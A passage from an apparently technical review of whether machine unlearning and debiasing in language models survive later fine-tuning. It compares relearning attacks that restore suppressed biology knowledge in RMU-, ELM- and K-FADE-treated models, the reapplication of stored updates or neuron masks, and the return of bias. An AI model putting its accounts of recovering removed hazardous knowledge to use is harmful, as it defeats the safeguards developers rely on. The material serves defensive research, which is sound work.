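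They then fine-tuned models treated with K-FADE, RMU and a third method, ELM, for 200 steps of eight passages each. All three regained nearly all their lost accuracy in biology after training on a few of the forgotten documents or on harmless biology papers. Even training on Wikipedia articles restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia articles best, but not the biology papers.

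*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a different result for variants of RMU. A small number of forgotten or related samples restored the knowledge completely, while unrelated samples did not. The two studies may define "unrelated" differently, since 1,600 Wikipedia passages could include some relevant ones on biology. The safest assumption for a developer is that relearning becomes easier as the new data get closer to the suppressed subject.

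A model may also fail to relearn because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained a set of unlearned Llama-3.1-8B models. After unlearning with RMU, retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy, but some of the other models appeared to resist relearning because unlearning had damaged them in general. A relearning test should therefore also check that the model can still learn something else.

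Newer methods resist retraining better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the attacker trains the unlearned model's feed-forward activations to match those of the original. Accuracy returned almost to its old level after unlearning by gradient ascent, but it recovered several times less with the paper's own method than with the next best. An attacker who has the original model would not need this attack, but it helps measure how much suppressed knowledge remains in the unlearned model.

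### Applying a stored update again

McKinney and colleagues propose to accept that fine-tuning weakens the suppression and to repair it afterwards. The developer stores the difference between the unlearned and original weights, and adds it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \left(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Adding the unlearning update again takes one addition per weight and no training. It only partly restored the suppression, but it lowered biology accuracy even in models fine-tuned directly on the forgotten documents, and it worked considerably better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. The main results of this test cover only the biology questions, so they don't show how much the addition reduces general ability. The reduction could be larger than the first time, because the formula describes a model fine-tuned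 from the original weights. In the experiment, the models were fine-tuned from the unlearned weights, which already contain the update, so adding it again applies it twice.

The method suits a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service. The customers never receive the weights, so the company can add the update after every fine-tuning run. If the company releases the weights, whoever fine-tunes the model can leave the update out, just as they could leave out a mask supplied in separate code. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE is not an effective defence for open models.

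### Whether a neuron mask could be reapplied

A developer could do the same with a list of neurons, with the advantage that setting their outgoing vectors to zero removes their outputs completely, whatever fine-tuning did to them. Suppose a neuron's outgoing vector is $w$, so the stored update for pruning it is $-w$. If fine-tuning the original model changes the vector to $w+d$, adding the update leaves $d$, whereas setting the vector to zero removes $d$ as well. If the neuron was pruned before fine-tuning and regrew only to $0.3w$, adding the update would give $-0.7w$, reversing the direction of the neuron's output. The developer should therefore store the neurons' positions rather than the change in their weights.

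If fine-tuning with the mask on has already moved the behaviour to other neurons, though, as in the earlier two-neuron example, masking again changes nothing because the masked neurons are already zero. A developer who controls the weights could instead fine-tune without the mask and put it back afterwards. With the mask off, the original neurons still produce the behaviour during fine-tuning, which leaves less error for other neurons to correct. This follows from the gradients, but the studies here haven't tested it on a bias mask.

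It also assumes that the neurons keep their roles during fine-tuning, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version and found that 75.4% of neurons favoured the same token most in both. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected the 200 most important neurons for refusal, for naming capitals and for verb agreement in the original and instruction-tuned versions of two small models. Only 8% to 29% of the neurons were selected in both versions.

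These findings are compatible because a neuron can favour the same word as before and still drop out of the top 200. The overlap expected by chance is less than one neuron, so an 8% overlap means that some neurons keep their roles. But an old list could miss most of the neurons that a new search would select.

The closest direct test is in *CRANE* (2026), which identified neurons specific to a language in Llama-2-7B and silenced the same positions in the chat version without searching again. The chat model still got worse at the target language, so the mask kept part of its effect. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) restored neurons rather than silencing them. It kept copies of neurons important for safety and transplanted them into models that harmful fine-tuning had changed. This made the models considerably safer without further training, and they kept most of their accuracy on the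 new tasks. *NLSR* replaces only neurons that fine-tuning has visibly changed, a precaution that would also suit a mask.

Masks on other units may last longer. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to suppress knowledge while the model runs, and reports that attacks including further fine-tuning changed the forgetting by less than 1%. The suppression stays on during that test, so the test does not measure what happens if an owner switches it off.

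For stereotypes, the nearest equivalent is a stored set of weight changes. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained low-rank adapters to remove stereotypes from the original versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, then loaded them unchanged into the instruction-tuned versions. The StereoSet stereotype score (ideally 50) fell from 65.2 to 53.6 in Mistral and from 66.0 to 50.8 in Llama. Language-modelling scores fell by 0.02 and 1.24 points respectively. The adapters change many weights at once, so the experiment doesn't show that a short list of neurons would transfer equally well.

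Liu and colleagues conclude that if a developer debiased the original model once, every model fine-tuned from it would be essentially unbiased. Their experiment doesn't support this, because they added the adapters after fine-tuning, not before.

### Bias relearned from new data

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, debiased seven BERT-type models using three methods that all involved further training. They then fine-tuned the models on three tasks: guessing people's occupations from their biographies, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured bias every 500 steps in two of the models, and it rose during fine-tuning on all three tasks.

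They give two reasons. The new texts can be biased, as in one dataset that contained 139,575 masculine words but only 55,588 feminine ones. The labels can also be biased. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are both harmless, but labelling the second as following from the first teaches the model a stereotype.

This rise in bias differs from the return of a forgotten fact. Bias also rose in models that had never been debiased, so much of it may have been learned from the new data, whether or not traces of the old bias remained. Part of the rise may have occurred only because each model began fine-tuning with an untrained classifier, which could hardly treat nurses and surgeons differently until it had learned something about occupations.

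Jin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that fine-tuning does not affect debiased models. Kaneko and colleagues reply that this study covered one model and two datasets. Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They fine-tuned BERT on between 100 and 10,000 examples and varied the share that mentioned women. Bias afterwards depended on the new data, and the lowest score after fine-tuning was roughly the debiased model's score before it. Debiasing can therefore seem permanent when the new data is small or has little bias.

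*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on newer models, covering 235 fine-tuned variants of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, all trained on harmless conversations. On a shortened version of BBQ, fairness got worse overall. In a quarter of the variants, accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell by 13 percentage points or more. Fine-tuning on programming exercises also lowered this accuracy and increased bias on the clear questions, although such exercises hardly teach stereotypes. Perhaps the models had become less likely to answer "unknown", which would expose associations they already had.

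Qwen's fairness held up best after fine-tuning. It had started with 95% accuracy on the ambiguous questions, compared with 57% for Llama, and is the only one of the four models for which Taraghi and colleagues describe debiasing as part of the developer's training. This is encouraging, but the models differ in too many other ways to credit the debiasing. The fine-tuning method also mattered. (IA)³, which trains only multipliers, caused no significant loss of fairness, while methods that add trained vectors to the prompt did the most harm.

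Taraghi and colleagues did not debias any models before fine-tuning them, so they couldn't compare a debiased model with an untouched one. That comparison is needed because fine-tuning can reduce measured bias by accident. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) fine-tuned three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on debiased text and got inconsistent results. Much of the apparent improvement may have come from fine-tuning itself, regardless of the text used.
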